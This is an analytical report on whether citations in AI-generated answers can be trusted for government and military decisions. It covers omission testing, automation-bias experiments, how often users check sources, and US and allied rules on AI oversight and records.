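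An analyst has to separate underlying information from assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition used to frame or support an argument, and a judgement is a conclusion drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, analysts should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. In the convoy brief, an analyst might write, "We assume that the approach road can bear 62 tonnes; if it can't, the convoy must go south," which would lead any reader to ask about the road.

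The directive assigns probability ranges to terms that express uncertainty. "Likely" or "probable" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95%, and "roughly even chance" 45% to 55%. These terms describe the likelihood of an event, which is separate from an analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgement. The directive forbids combining a confidence level with a degree of likelihood in one sentence.

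Readers can use the scale to find an error that is easy to miss in a cited brief. Suppose one source says the road will likely be dry by Friday, and another says the bridge will likely be free of other traffic. If each has a 70% chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. A brief that cites both sources and concludes that the route will "likely" be usable overstates the odds, although it uses the same word as its sources.

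Analysts must also assess plausible alternatives, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. They should name indicators that would make an alternative more or less likely. For the convoy, one alternative is that the road fails under the first vehicles, and standing water beside the road would make this more likely.

The directive groups nine requirements as tradecraft standards. Citations provide evidence for only some of them.

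| Tradecraft standard | What a citation can show |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources | Which source the analyst used, but not how good it is |
| Express and explain uncertainty | At most, that a source used the word "likely" |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | That a sentence reports a source, provided markers never appear on inferences |
| Analyse alternatives | Nothing about whether the analyst considered the right ones |
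| Address relevance and implications | Nothing |
| Argue clearly and logically | That single steps have support, but not that they are sufficient |
| Explain changes from earlier judgements | What the earlier product said |
| Make accurate judgements | Nothing beyond the accuracy of the facts reported |
| Use effective visual information | Where the data in a chart came from |

### Tests for completeness

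The headquarters can test what a system leaves out by planting documents. It copies its library, adds a report containing a fact that should change the answer, and asks the question. The report should look like the real ones and shouldn't repeat the question's wording, which would make it too easy for the search to find. Suppose the headquarters plants 40 reports and the answers reflect 30. If the log shows that the search missed six of the other ten and found four that the model didn't use, the developers know how many omissions came from each part.

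A second search by a different method can reveal documents that nobody planted. A librarian could search by map square, for example, instead of by the words of the question. If the first search finds 20 relevant documents and the second finds 15, with 12 appearing in both, then the first search found 12 of the second's 15, or 80%. That suggests the first search found about 80% of all the relevant documents, so the total is about 25. The two searches together found 23, so about two are still missing. This estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both tend to miss the same documents, such as scanned pages with no readable text, the true number missing will be higher.

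A model's rephrasing of the question makes a weak second search. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) compared original questions with queries that six models generated from them. With all six models, the original questions found more of the relevant pages, by 7 to 13 percentage points on average. The best model's queries still did better on 12% of questions, so generated queries are worth adding but shouldn't replace the original. In the same study, returning more results per search raised the share of relevant pages found by 9 to 11 points. But when the agent started from a misleading hint, the additional pages did not make its answers measurably more accurate.

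Researchers most often test completeness with expert lists. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) describes how human assessors write down the separate facts, called nuggets, that a complete answer must contain and count how many appear. For the convoy, an engineer might list the bridge's rating, its condition, the loaded weight, the strength of the approach road and the threat on the route. The brief contains three of the five and scores 60%. That score is misleading, because omitting the approach road's strength is enough to make the recommendation wrong. It is safer to mark some facts as vital and fail any answer that omits one.

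TREC, NIST's evaluation of search systems, counts vital facts separately. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a paper by one participating team, noted that longer answers tended to score higher and that the fully automatic version of the scoring doesn't penalise length. A system could therefore score well with a ten-page answer that buries a vital fact, unless the testers limit length. The testers also have to keep the list of necessary facts secret. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) found that a system's score for these facts rose by 44% to 59% when it knew the list in advance.

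Expert lists work best for questions that recur. An engineer can write one list for all bridge crossings, and the headquarters can use it to check both test answers and live ones. For a new question, someone has to work out what a complete answer would contain, which takes most of the effort of answering it.

Using a language model as a judge doesn't avoid that work. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on clinical notes that AI systems might write from a consultation. They removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

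Judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the two best methods still flagged only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete ones. These judges also had the full transcript, whereas a judge that sees only the convoy brief and its four sources can't list a fact about the road. Before using a judge, an agency can test it on planted omissions. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) does this by deleting key findings from research agents' records of their reasoning.

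### Whether human analysts omit less

Human analysts also leave things out, which is presumably why Directive 203 mentions contrary information. A fair test would give analysts and an AI system the same questions, library and time. Experts would then count the vital facts missing from each set of answers without knowing who wrote them. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find for intelligence or military staff work.

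The closest evidence comes from medicine. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes written by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations, and all 98 differed from the transcript in at least one material way. In the larger of the two collections, notes averaged about 11 material discrepancies each, and missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies of every grade. The same team checked 565 notes from three commercial AI products and found at least one verified failure in 31%. The two checks used different criteria, so they don't show that the AI products omit less. A clinician may also leave out a detail because it doesn't matter. The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI systems, and clinical notes are very different from route planning.

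People may be better at noticing omissions than at avoiding them. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as other errors, unlike the model judges. Likewise, an engineer reading the convoy brief could ask about the road without a document to prompt her.

Even if staff officers and search software missed relevant information equally often, the risks could differ. Two staff officers trained in different units may overlook different things, so one can catch what the other missed. If every headquarters uses the same search software, and that software fails to connect a question about a bridge with a report about a road, every planner who asks about the bridge will get a brief that omits the report.

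## Whether people check the sources

An engineer would probably notice that the convoy brief leaves out the approach road, but only if someone shows her the brief. Premise 6 of the citation argument is that a competent person compares the answer with its sources before anyone acts on it. Agencies often call this keeping a human in the loop, a phrase that can mean any of four things.

| What the person has | In the bridge example | How it can be missing |
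|---|---|---|
| Opportunity to check | The marker opens the survey, and the planner has time to read it | She isn't cleared to open the survey, or the convoy leaves in two minutes |
| The act of checking | She opens the survey and finds the row for this bridge | She sees the marker and moves on |
| Competence to judge | She knows that a rating for single vehicles at walking pace doesn't cover a convoy | She finds the number 70 and stops reading |
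| Authority to overrule | She can stop the convoy, or reach someone who can | Her colonel has already announced the route |

An office that only gives people the opportunity to check sources can still claim to have a human in the loop. GOV.UK Chat's form of human review is one example. The officials who released reports with invented references also had the opportunity to check them.

Perry sets a higher standard for control, requiring that commanders keep the power to override, audit and understand a model's output. He also observes that rank and culture often suppress dissent in planning sessions, so a captain who finds the 50-tonne figure in the survey may be ignored even if entitled to object.

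A check works only if all four conditions hold. If each holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, people will catch about 66% (0.9⁴) of the errors that the source could reveal.

### Automation bias among the public and cadets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead to errors of commission, such as a planner sending the convoy north because the system wrongly answered "Yes", and errors of omission, such as her never asking about the road because the system raised no alarm.

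The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can be just as harmful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Telling staff to distrust the machine is therefore not a safe remedy.

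The largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting comes from Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, which a journal published in 2024. They surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten rounds of this task:

1. The person saw a partly hidden aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether it was friendly or hostile.
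2. In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing. Whether the advice was right was random.
3. The person kept the first answer or changed it.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of changing was 19% for the people least familiar with AI, 29% for those with moderate familiarity, and 22% for the most familiar. These figures include switches to correct answers, so they measure willingness to defer to the AI, not just bias. They suggest that some familiarity with AI can make people more deferential, which matters to an agency planning a one-hour introduction to its new assistant. The fieldwork was done in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like today's.

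Kahn and her co-authors repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

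Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44% and 45% of trials. Those figures probably overstate aversion to AI advice. They are based on as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so they seem to include people whose first answer was already right and didn't need changing.

The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but training may not be the cause. West Point selects its students, only 45% of the cadets invited took part, and the two surveys were three years apart. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't prove training made the difference.

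Checking was also much easier in the experiment than it is for a planner with a cited answer. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and they could check the advice by looking at the picture again. The planner usually has no answer of her own, and she has to open a document and read it to check the system's answer. She may have more than ten seconds to do this, but she also has other work to do.

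People may check sources less as systems become more accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. A planner who has found the right rating behind fifty markers in a row has good reason to expect it behind the next one, and will be less likely to check.

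Neither survey used a language model or gave people sources to open. Kahn and colleagues describe their survey as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, so there is little other evidence about soldiers. A trial in which working planners or analysts read cited answers, some of them wrong, would be much better evidence about premise 6.

### What citations do to trust

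Experiments on citations have mostly used the general public. For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice. The answers had no citations, one or five, depending on the participant's group. The citations came from a Google search for pages that matched the finished answer, so they were all post-rationalisations. For some participants, the software replaced these citations with links found for other people's questions.

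Participants rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. One citation raised trust almost as much as five did, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

The safest conclusion from the paper's published figures is that citations raised trust slightly, and relevant ones more than random ones. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that trust rose even when the citations were random. In the statistical model, a relevant citation adds 0.39 points and a random one only about 0.13, and the paper reports no separate test of whether 0.13 differs from zero. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

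Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied users' choices instead of ratings. On their website, users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems side by side, and voted for the one they preferred. In about 12,000 votes from spring 2025, users tended to prefer the answer with more citations. The estimated effect was 0.209, and a one-unit difference on the study's scale would turn an even contest into one of about 55 to 45.

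The researchers then had a language model judge whether the citations in about 800 conversations supported the statements they were attached to. Supporting citations had an effect of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, which is practically the same. Citations that contradicted the statement had no clear effect.

These are correlations, and answers with more citations may have won votes because they were also more thorough. But if voters had been opening the links, answers with irrelevant citations should have lost some votes. A supplier that tunes its system to win votes like these has almost as much reason to add an irrelevant citation as a supporting one.

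### How often people open a source

Browsing records suggest that people rarely open the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Users clicked on a link in Google's AI-generated summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Pew counted only the first three links in each summary, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. Most everyday searches also don't need checking, because little depends on the answer.

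In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. Checking meant moving the mouse over the citation marker, which revealed only the web address, so participants presumably read the sources even less often. Those who checked tended to give the answer a lower trust rating, perhaps because doubt had led them to check. Participants who saw a random link rated later answers about as highly as before.

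Observing whether people check sources is more reliable than asking them. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid references in research papers, 86.7% of respondents said they verify citations, yet 41.5% admitted to risky practices. If the same people answered both questions, at least 28% gave both answers. *GhostCite* treats this combination as a sign of self-reporting bias.

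Results from lay users can show how people respond to a marker when they have no training and little at stake. Trained staff should do better because they have a duty to get the answer right and often know the subject, and the cadets' results suggest that such differences matter. Lay results are still relevant to government because most people with access to GenAI.mil are not analysts, and even a specialist is a lay reader of documents outside her field.

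Training also doesn't give people more time to check sources. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 peer reviewers, who know their subject and whose task is to scrutinise papers before publication. Of these, 178 (88%) named lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations.

### The cost of a full check

The four AI search engines tested in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gave an average of nine citations in each answer that had any. Three minutes per citation is a reasonable assumption for opening the document, finding the passage and reading enough around it to notice any conditions on the claim. At that rate, checking nine citations would take 27 minutes, and checking a staff paper with 40 would take two hours.

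Suppose an officer needs three hours to write such a paper unaided, and 20 minutes to prompt the system and edit its draft. The system saves 160 minutes, but a full check takes 120, leaving a net saving of 40 minutes. If each citation takes four minutes to check instead of three, there is no saving. Tracing a single figure back to the engineer's notes could take longer than writing the paper unaided.

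The officer who writes the paper unaided spends much of the three hours reading the sources. The system saves time largely by sparing the officer that reading, but under premise 6 someone must still do it. Checking a finished statement is usually quicker than finding the evidence and writing the statement, so the system can still save some time. But a supplier can't fairly claim both the full time saving and the full benefit of human review.

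Time pressure makes a full check even less likely. Perry notes that many commanders prefer an 80 percent solution delivered quickly to a perfect one that arrives too late. Commanders with this preference won't wait two hours for someone to open 40 documents.

### Checking only what the decision turns on

Supporters of citations reasonably reply that nobody needs to check all 40. The planner can ask of each statement whether she would decide differently if it were false. That might leave five, such as the bridge's rating and the loaded weight of the vehicles. She can check those in 15 minutes, or spend ten minutes on each and still finish within the hour. Without citations, she would first have to find a source for each one.

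Choosing statements this way protects the decision much better than a random sample does. If two of the 40 statements are wrong, a random check of five has only a 24% chance of including at least one of them. If one of the wrong statements is among the five that matter, the planner will check it. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often the system errs.

Selective checking also has weaknesses. The planner has to know which facts matter, and if she doesn't know that approach roads can fail, she won't look for information about them. If she picks her five facts from the answer, she can't pick one that the answer omits. She can avoid both problems by starting from an engineer's list of vital facts.

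She should also record which statements she checked. Otherwise the next office may read that "a planner has reviewed" the paper and assume she checked all 40. If that office copies one of the 35 she didn't check into an order, the statement will have passed through two human reviews without anyone opening its source.

### Designs meant to increase checking

The peer reviewers mostly wanted help finding and judging the evidence rather than a program that would do the whole check for them. Some suggested a pop-up card beside the text with information about the cited source. Several research teams have built similar interfaces.

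**Highlighted passages.** In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlights the facts in the question that its answer relies on. When 63 students judged whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct, they took nearly 25% less time with highlights, about 47 seconds per answer. Faster checking helps only if people still notice errors. The paper cites earlier research in which poor highlights made readers less accurate, and compares its own results with findings that misleading citations lead people to trust wrong answers. Highlights also draw attention away from the rest of the text. If the model left "single vehicles at walking pace" out of its answer, it may well not highlight that phrase in the survey either.

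*PaperTrail* (2026) divides an answer into individual claims and shows the matching evidence from the source papers beside each one. Its developers compared it with ordinary source links in a study of 26 people in research roles. In the convoy brief, a display like this would at least make it obvious that the recommendation has no source of its own.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether people use AI advice better when they can see where it conflicts. Some participants saw only the AI's overall recommendation. Others also saw separate advice based on each kind of input, an explanation in ordinary language, or both. Participants accepted correct advice or rejected wrong advice 61.8% of the time with the overall recommendation alone, and 66.9% of the time with both additions.

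Results improved because people accepted the advice more often, not because they got better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all versions, participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice, but also about 28% of the right advice. The AI was right in 75% of trials, so accepting all its advice would have scored 75%. All four groups scored lower than that, which means human review made the results worse on this task. A cited source could help where these displays did not, because it gives readers evidence from outside the model, but only if they open it.

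A warning that reminds users to double-check is easy to add, which may be why so many products have one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which a warning about AI as a source reduced people's general trust in it, but did not reduce the influence of specific false content on their reasoning.

**Required sign-off.** An agency could block an order until a named person has approved the statements that matter most. This settles who is responsible, but a busy officer can tick five boxes without opening a source. A stricter form would leave the figure blank and have the officer type it in from the survey, along with any conditions. The officer could also write down what they expect before seeing the answer, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. *To trust or to think*, an earlier study cited in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed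 AI advisors*, reports that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance.

Each extra step takes time, and staff may find ways round it. An agency can test whether a sign-off is worth requiring by planting wrong citations in practice papers and comparing how many errors officers catch with and without it. It should also count how many correct statements they reject, since officers who became suspicious of everything would also catch more errors.

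## What government and defence rules require

An agency can plant wrong citations in practice papers to see whether its staff catch them, but it may have no duty to do so. Some of the rules in force at the end of 2026 apply to agencies that use AI, and others apply to companies that sell it or to programmers who write code with it.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

The broadest US rule is memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), as the memorandum is titled, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety. If a caseworker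 refuses a benefit mainly because of an AI output that the claimant fails the residence rule, the use is probably high-impact, even though a person made the decision.

For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects the results it expects in practice (an agency that can't see inside the model can put questions to it and study the answers);
- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the quality of the data, the possible harms and the costs, have someone in the agency who did not work on the system review it, and have a named person sign to accept the risk;
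- monitor the system in use, with periodic human review where feasible;
- train the people who interpret its output and act on it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public comment on the system.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document these practices, and they must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. Small, short pilots are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical operations, and the agency must normally publish a summary of each waiver. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant suing over a missing test would have to rely on another law.

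These practices directly address premise 6 of the citation argument, that someone competent checks. They partly address premise 4, because the assessment must consider whether the data is good enough for the purpose. The agency decides what to test, so it could measure how often citations support the answers, or only how often the answers are right. Vought asks agencies to plan for traceability, by which he means the ability to track and audit datasets, not individual answers.

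The memorandum does not cover AI used as part of a national security system. By statute, that term includes systems for intelligence, weapons and the command of forces, but not routine business systems such as payroll and logistics. The memorandum might therefore cover a tool that schedules ordinary deliveries between depots, but not the same tool when a headquarters uses it to plan a convoy in a war zone. Intelligence agencies also don't have to follow the minimum practices, although Vought encourages them to.

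### When human review removes the other safeguards

Whether a use of AI counts as high-impact depends largely on whether its output is a principal basis for a decision. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the US government, applied this test to recruitment. MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* reports that using AI to summarise a candidate's file is generally not high-impact if an official then reviews the file independently and decides on that basis, but is high-impact if the official approves the summary without reviewing the file.

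FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* quotes OPM's reasoning that independent review and adoption "supply the decision's own justification". That reasoning is sound if the official actually reads the file, because she then has her own reasons for the decision and the AI has only helped her find them.

An agency has to classify a use before it knows how officials will behave. If it expects them to read every file, it may record the use as not high-impact. If they then read only 90% of 1,000 files, 100 decisions will rest on the AI's summary alone. The classification also releases the agency from OMB's requirement to monitor the system, which is one way it might have discovered the problem. OPM still requires agencies to keep hiring actions documented and auditable, so an auditor could look for decisions made before anyone opened the file.

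Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clear instructions. But he told FedScoop that agencies have often treated a tool as not high-impact because it doesn't make the decision itself, although it can have a large effect on the outcome. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, sees the opposite problem, in which "overly cautious" agencies assume that any use of AI in hiring is high-impact.

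### What suppliers must provide

A second OMB memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires agencies to write two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", into their contracts for language models. Truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. In a May 2026 letter, the Department of Energy (2026) describes these as principles that agencies must enforce when they buy language models. The memorandum exempts national security systems and lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

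Citations are optional under the memorandum. Every supplier must provide an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or system, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. An agency may also ask about matters such as features that make a model cite its sources or otherwise show where its output came from. It can therefore buy a model that cites nothing, or one whose citations nobody has tested, and still comply.

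The General Services Administration (GSA) came closer to requiring citations. In 2025 it promoted Perplexity partly by saying that its answers rest on verifiable sources. In March 2026 it published a draft clause for AI contracts, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Under the draft, systems that retrieve documents would have had to provide "complete source attribution", with direct links to the "materials used in response generation" and relevant excerpts from them.

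Links would have helped agencies check premise 1, and excerpts would have helped them check premise 2. The word "used" also relates to premise 3, but in practice suppliers could probably have delivered no more than a list of what the search returned.

GSA issued the final clause in September, after industry criticism of the drafts, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is a deviation from GSA's existing regulations, although Mondaq's headline, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), calls it a final rule. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that the deviation will serve as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The clause binds suppliers through new GSA contracts, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones.

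According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, suppliers must now offer "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight, intervention and traceability. If a system uses retrieval, reasoning or a series of actions by an AI agent, the supplier must give the government access to a summary of the recorded steps through an audit trail and any user interface. The clause does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning. MeriTalk doesn't mention links or excerpts, so it is unclear whether the draft's duty to attribute sources was kept. An auditor would learn very little from a summary such as "searched the library, found eight passages, wrote an answer".

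Three other changes affect how useful the clause is for checking answers.

The draft clause counted logs and metadata as government data, which the government would own. Mondaq reports that the final clause excludes both from its definition of the system's outputs. An agency may be able to consult an audit trail without owning it, so it should keep its own copy of any records an investigator might need.

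The clause requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy. It also requires acknowledgement of uncertainty when reliable information conflicts. According to FedScoop, the government may run automated tests of truthfulness and suspend use of the model at any time. An agency could use these tests to measure whether citations support the model's claims, but FedScoop does not describe testing as mandatory.

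**Contractors' own use of AI.** The clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature. It generally doesn't apply to models that a contractor uses internally. A similar clause in Australia would probably not have covered Deloitte's report with the invented references, because the department was buying a report, not an AI system. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to disclose every AI system they used to perform the contract.

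### What counts as a federal record

In August 2026 the US National Archives explained how far the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to document their decisions, covers AI prompts, answers and logs. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. Whether the material becomes a record depends on how people use it, such as relying on it for a decision, circulating it, or saving it in an agency system. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that the guidance offers no "one size fits all" approach.

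The planner's exchange about the bridge shows how the parts of one answer can have different status:

- If she saves the answer in the headquarters' system and uses it for the movement order, it is probably a record.
- Her question is probably a record too if the agency's system captured it and she circulated it or used it for official purposes.
- If she switched on the tool's history feature only to refresh her own memory, and nobody used the history for a decision, it is probably a personal file.
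- A list of retrieved passages that exists only on the supplier's servers is not necessarily something the agency has "received".

The last item matters most to an auditor because the list shows which version of the survey the model had. The guidance also allows agencies to destroy some AI material that does count as a record. They can destroy "transitory" records once they no longer need them, and "intermediary" records once they have created the record that follows. If the headquarters treats the answer as an intermediary record, it could keep the movement order and delete the answer it was based on.

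An agency can still decide to keep more. The National Archives describes an agency that preserves the prompts its staff use to search for documents requested under freedom of information law, in case it has to explain the search to a court. A headquarters could do the same for any AI answer it uses to route a convoy. The memorandum also notes that agencies' records policies must protect the rights of people affected by government action, which is a reason to keep the evidence behind a refused benefit.

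### Rules for defence software, weapons and publications

The most specific defence rule about checking AI output concerns code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (Instruction 8430.01, 2026) took effect on 8 September and is binding across the department, including for national security systems. It treats AI-generated code as "unverified input". At a minimum, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to security or safety. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, and each project must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test software.

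These rules cover software but not analysis. If a model writes a line of route-planning code that limits the bridge to 70 tonnes, a person has to approve that line, because an error could cause a vehicle to fall into the river. If the model puts the same figure in a brief for the commander, the instruction doesn't require anyone to approve it. The difference makes some sense, because a program may apply a faulty line thousands of times without anyone looking at it again. The commander reads the brief before deciding, but may not open the survey to check the figure.

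The instruction may still help with cited answers, because the tool that writes them is software. For each "AI-enabled capability", the department's organisations must define measurable performance benchmarks, verify the results before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. This requirement appears in a section on AI in software development, so some organisations may read it as covering only coding tools. If it applies more broadly, organisations must also choose benchmarks for systems like GenAI.mil. These could include how well citations support the answers, but the instruction doesn't specify any benchmarks.

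Defence test policy leaves a similar choice. The Department of War requires testers to evaluate whether software is effective and suitable in realistic mission environments, following separate Instructions 5000.89 and 5000.98. A realistic test of the bridge tool would have planners use it on real routes under time pressure. Testers could then check whether the answers were right and whether planners opened the survey and noticed its conditions. Organisations can request exceptions to Instruction 8430.01.

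Directive 3000.09, the best-known US defence rule on AI, applies only to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires rigorous testing and requires these weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A chatbot that advises a planner is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover its citations, even if the advice leads to a strike.

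Congress also sets AI policy through the annual defence authorisation acts. The 2023 act included the Advancing American AI Act, one of the laws behind M-25-21. It requires agencies to list their uses of AI, but the list that Vought requires them to publish leaves out the defence department and the intelligence agencies. The act for fiscal year 2026 directed the defence department to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models, which could include tests of citations.

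Under a defence instruction on public affairs, defence organisations should also have a plan for staff to oversee and approve the output of generative AI before they use it to produce information for public release, according to ExecutiveGov. However, a press officer can approve a text without looking up any of its references.

### The rules set against the premises

The table lists the US rules that can apply to a question-answering system. Its last column covers four premises: the source exists, it supports the statement, it influenced the statement, and the cited statements together justify the conclusion.

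| Rule | Records | Performance tests | Human checking (premise 6) | Accurate, current sources (premise 4) | Premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, for high-impact uses | Required | Required | Required | In part, through the data assessment | Not mentioned |
| M-26-04, for buying language models | Not mentioned | Agency may ask for results | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Citation feature optional; model must admit conflicting evidence |
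| GSA contract clause | Summary of steps | Government may run them | Supplier provides the means | Not mentioned | Uncertainty when information conflicts |
| Federal Records Act guidance | Depends on use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Instruction 8430.01 | Required for AI-generated code | Required | Required for critical code | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

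Four of the five rules deal with records and three with human checking. None clearly requires anyone to measure how often citations support their statements, whether the sources influenced the answer, or what the answer left out. The GSA clause may, however, have kept part of the draft's duty to attribute sources. The intelligence community's Directives 203 and 206 go further on source quality and contrary evidence, but they regulate what analysts write, not how well a system performs.

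A defender of these rules could point out that a general duty to test already covers citations, because an agency can hardly show that a system performs well without checking the citations it produces. General wording also lasts longer. If OMB had set a minimum score for citation precision in 2025, suppliers would have argued about which of the competing definitions applied.

But an agency can meet a general testing requirement with whatever test is convenient. It could ask 200 questions, find that 91% of the answers are correct, and record that the system passed, without anyone opening a source. Unless the agency also tests the citations, the only test of them will be the human check that the same rules require.

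### Britain, NATO, the European Union and Canada

The UK's main defence rule on AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It binds the ministry and the armed forces, and requires teams to apply the ministry's ethical principles throughout a system's life. Each main defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for applying them. The publication covers all kinds of AI, from logistics software to weapons, so teams have to work out what "dependable" means for a cited answer.

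NATO's principles are political commitments, not law. The alliance created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with members from the allied countries, to help put them into practice. It also asked the board to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a standard could require evidence about citations, but each ally would still decide what to require of its own forces.

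The European Union's AI Act is binding law and sets more detailed record-keeping duties. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. The developer must also state how accurate the system is and how it measured this, which goes beyond a general duty to test. Systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits count as high-risk, so the caseworker's tool could be covered.

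None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the duties will not apply to a headquarters' bridge tool even then. The European Defence Agency published a white paper on trustworthy AI in defence in 2025, but it is advisory.

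Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments that use software to make administrative decisions or to assist the people who make them. A department must check that the data the system uses is relevant, accurate and up to date. That data would include the rules a caseworker's tool retrieves. The department must also give the people affected a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. To be sure the explanation is true, it would have to test whether the system's answers come from the sources it cites.

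## What evidence would justify relying on a system

Canada's directive requires different evidence for different systems. A department fills in an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels, each with its own required safeguards. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* put "reversible and brief" decisions at the bottom of the scale and "irreversible and perpetual" ones at the top. The newer version, published by the Government of Canada, also counts the setting and the risks in the data. The directive's 2021 text, also published by the Government of Canada, excludes national security systems, but a headquarters could adopt the same tiered approach.

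### Grading a use by its worst error

A use is mission-critical if a wrong answer, or no answer when someone needs one, could make the mission fail or cause serious harm that nobody can undo in time. The same chatbot can therefore have both mission-critical and trivial uses.

The grade of evidence a system needs should depend on the most serious decision its output informs. If a system's summary of a report for a colonel's morning briefing omits a caveat, anyone who has the report can correct it within hours. A wrongly refused benefit is harder to put right, because some claimants never appeal, and an appeal can restore the money but not the flat a claimant lost in the meantime. If a system nominates a school as a military target and commanders strike it, no correction can undo the harm. A summary that the colonel will use to choose targets therefore needs the same evidence as a strike nomination.

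A standard could apply the same five claims to every use and require stronger evidence for them as errors become more harmful and harder to reverse. It would also need to require a log that auditors can use to trace answers.

| Claim | Briefing summary | Benefits decision | Strike nomination |
|---|---|---|---|
| People make no more serious errors with the system than without it | Staff compare a sample of summaries with the originals | Trial on past claims with a known right outcome | Trial at operational pace, run by testers from outside the command |
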